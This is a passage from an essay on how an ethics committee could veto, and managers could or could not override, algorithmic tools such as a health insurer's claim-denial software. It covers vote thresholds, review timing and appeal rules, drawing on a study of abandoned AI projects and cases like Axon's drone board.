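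The Axon vote was exactly two-thirds, so it would have met a two-thirds supermajority rule but not a three-quarters one. The March vote at the invented plan, six of eight, would have met both. If the rule had required unanimity, the two dissenters alone could have forced the tool through.

The number of votes required can depend on who bears the consequences of the tool's mistakes. For software that recommends denials, the invented plan could require five of the nine members to vote for approval, so that absences and ties lead to refusal. For software that only grants requests, it could require five votes to refuse, since the plan would pay for most of the errors and has a strong incentive to catch them.

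### When the committee sees the project

A veto is least disruptive before anyone has signed a contract or dismissed any staff. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, and found 91 cases in which an organization had abandoned a system. In 77 of these (85%), the organization abandoned the system only after putting it into use. About 5% ended at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot.

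The 85% comes from a database of public controversies, and a project that a company drops at its second meeting rarely causes one, so the figure does not estimate how often organizations stop too late. Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed people who work on AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, only one of which had reached deployment before it was abandoned. Together, the two sets of cases suggest that early cancellations are common but rarely become public, and that most of the systems people hear about were not stopped in time.

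In 5 of the 17 cases in which somebody thought the project should end, the respondent thought it should stop but the organization went ahead. Most respondents reported no set process for deciding whether to continue. The sample is very small, Chappidi and Singh recruited it through professional networks, and only one side of each disagreement answered the survey.

None of the five cases involved an objection that the respondent classed as ethical. The objections concerned matters such as performance, cost and what a client wanted. One respondent had warned that software for extracting details from leases would make things up, but the client wanted something that used AI. If managers override staff who say a product doesn't work, they are unlikely to listen more carefully to someone who says it works but is unethical, unless a rule makes them. Still, the five cases aren't evidence about vetoes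 based on values.

The invented plan should bring a project to its committee twice, before signing a contract and after a silent run. At the first hearing, the members can read the business case and judge the tool's aim and who would bear the consequences of its mistakes, but they can't yet know how many mistakes it makes. They can know that after the silent run, but by then the plan has spent money and some managers have staked their reputations on the result. If the committee had already accepted the aim, the second hearing could concentrate on the errors.

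Refused projects also come back. Chappidi and Singh left some cases out of their count because the operator had later reintroduced the system. HireVue, which sells hiring software, removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm but kept the algorithm. Malta stopped a video surveillance program and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. An operator that fixes the problem should be able to try again. To prevent returns without a fix, the invented plan's veto should cover any system that does the same job, including one that arrives inside a contractor's service, as nH Predict did at UnitedHealthcare.

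### Whether managers may override

| Body | What happens after it refuses | Who can read the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| US research ethics board | Officials may not approve the study | The researcher and the institution |
| Medicare Advantage utilization committee | The plan may not use the policy | CMS, on request |
| West Midlands Police committee | The chief constable may proceed | Anyone |
| Axon's board, until 2022 | The company could proceed | The company, unless the board published a report |

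The one-way rule, which lets managers add refusals but not reverse them, suits research because not running a study is usually safer for the people who would have been in it. They lose an uncertain benefit, and the researcher can redesign the experiment. Refusing a tool can leave an insurer's patients worse off. If the invented plan's committee refuses one that makes fewer wrong denials than the reviewers do, managers can't reverse the refusal under this rule.

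But the case for binding managers is also stronger at an insurer than at a university. While a dean who wants a grant gains a little if a risky study goes ahead, the people who would decide on an override at a health plan work for the organization that profits from uncontested errors. This reason doesn't apply when the plan itself pays for a tool's mistakes. The invented plan should therefore apply the one-way rule to software that can lead to a denial or delay, and let its chief executive override a refusal of anything else.

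Managers need to be able to ask the committee to reconsider a veto, but not to override it, because wrongly refusing a tool can hurt patients. They could run the refused tool without letting it affect coverage decisions, have outside physicians judge the results, and require a new vote within 30 days. The committee could still refuse, but if the tool had produced fewer wrong denials, it would have to explain in writing why that result hadn't changed its decision.

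Under company law, a private insurer's directors can normally abolish a value committee they created or rewrite its charter, which they can't do with the utilization committee that Medicare requires. They can make a veto harder to reverse by having the plan promise members, in its coverage documents, that it will not use denial software the committee has refused. The surviving claims in the Lokken lawsuit rest on a promise of this kind, so a plan that made one would at least need legal advice before overriding a veto.

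A public agency is different because the law often obliges it to act. A welfare office has to process applications and look for fraud, and a committee that could block every method would be overruling the legislature. An elected official should be able to override the committee, but only in public, in writing and after a delay of perhaps 60 days, so that the city council and the press can respond. This protects people less than a binding veto would, because welfare recipients are a small share of voters and a politician may gain support by being hard on them. Where a system helps decide whether someone goes to jail or loses the income they live on, a legislature could itself enact a one-way rule that makes the committee's refusals binding, which would give those refusals an elected body's authority.

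Managers will object that an unelected committee shouldn't overrule people who can be held to account. A chief executive can lose her job over a bad decision, and regulators and patients can take the company to court. Committee members risk almost nothing by refusing, and they never meet the patients who would have benefited. In the Axon vote, for example, four of the 12 members were willing to let a narrow pilot proceed. If the drone had replaced even a few police shootings, a binding veto would have led to avoidable deaths.

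An insurer's executives answer mainly to shareholders, who gain from uncontested denials. A patient who doesn't know that a denial was wrong won't sue, complain to a regulator or change plans, so managers are least accountable for the errors that worry the committee most. The committee also wouldn't run the company. It can't buy software, set premiums or decide what Medicare covers, and after a refusal the managers can still choose any other lawful way to do the work. The committee would be unelected, but so are research boards, and universities still decide what to study.

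This reply is persuasive for an insurer's denial software but less so for an agency whose head answers to voters. It also doesn't remove the worry that a committee can be wrong for years without facing consequences. The invented plan could make its committee answer for refusals as well as approvals. Each year the committee would publish every vote and, for each refused tool that had completed a silent run, how many wrong denials the tool would have made and how many the reviewers made. If the refused tools would consistently have made far fewer wrong denials than the reviewers, the members would have to defend their vetoes to the people who had gone without care.
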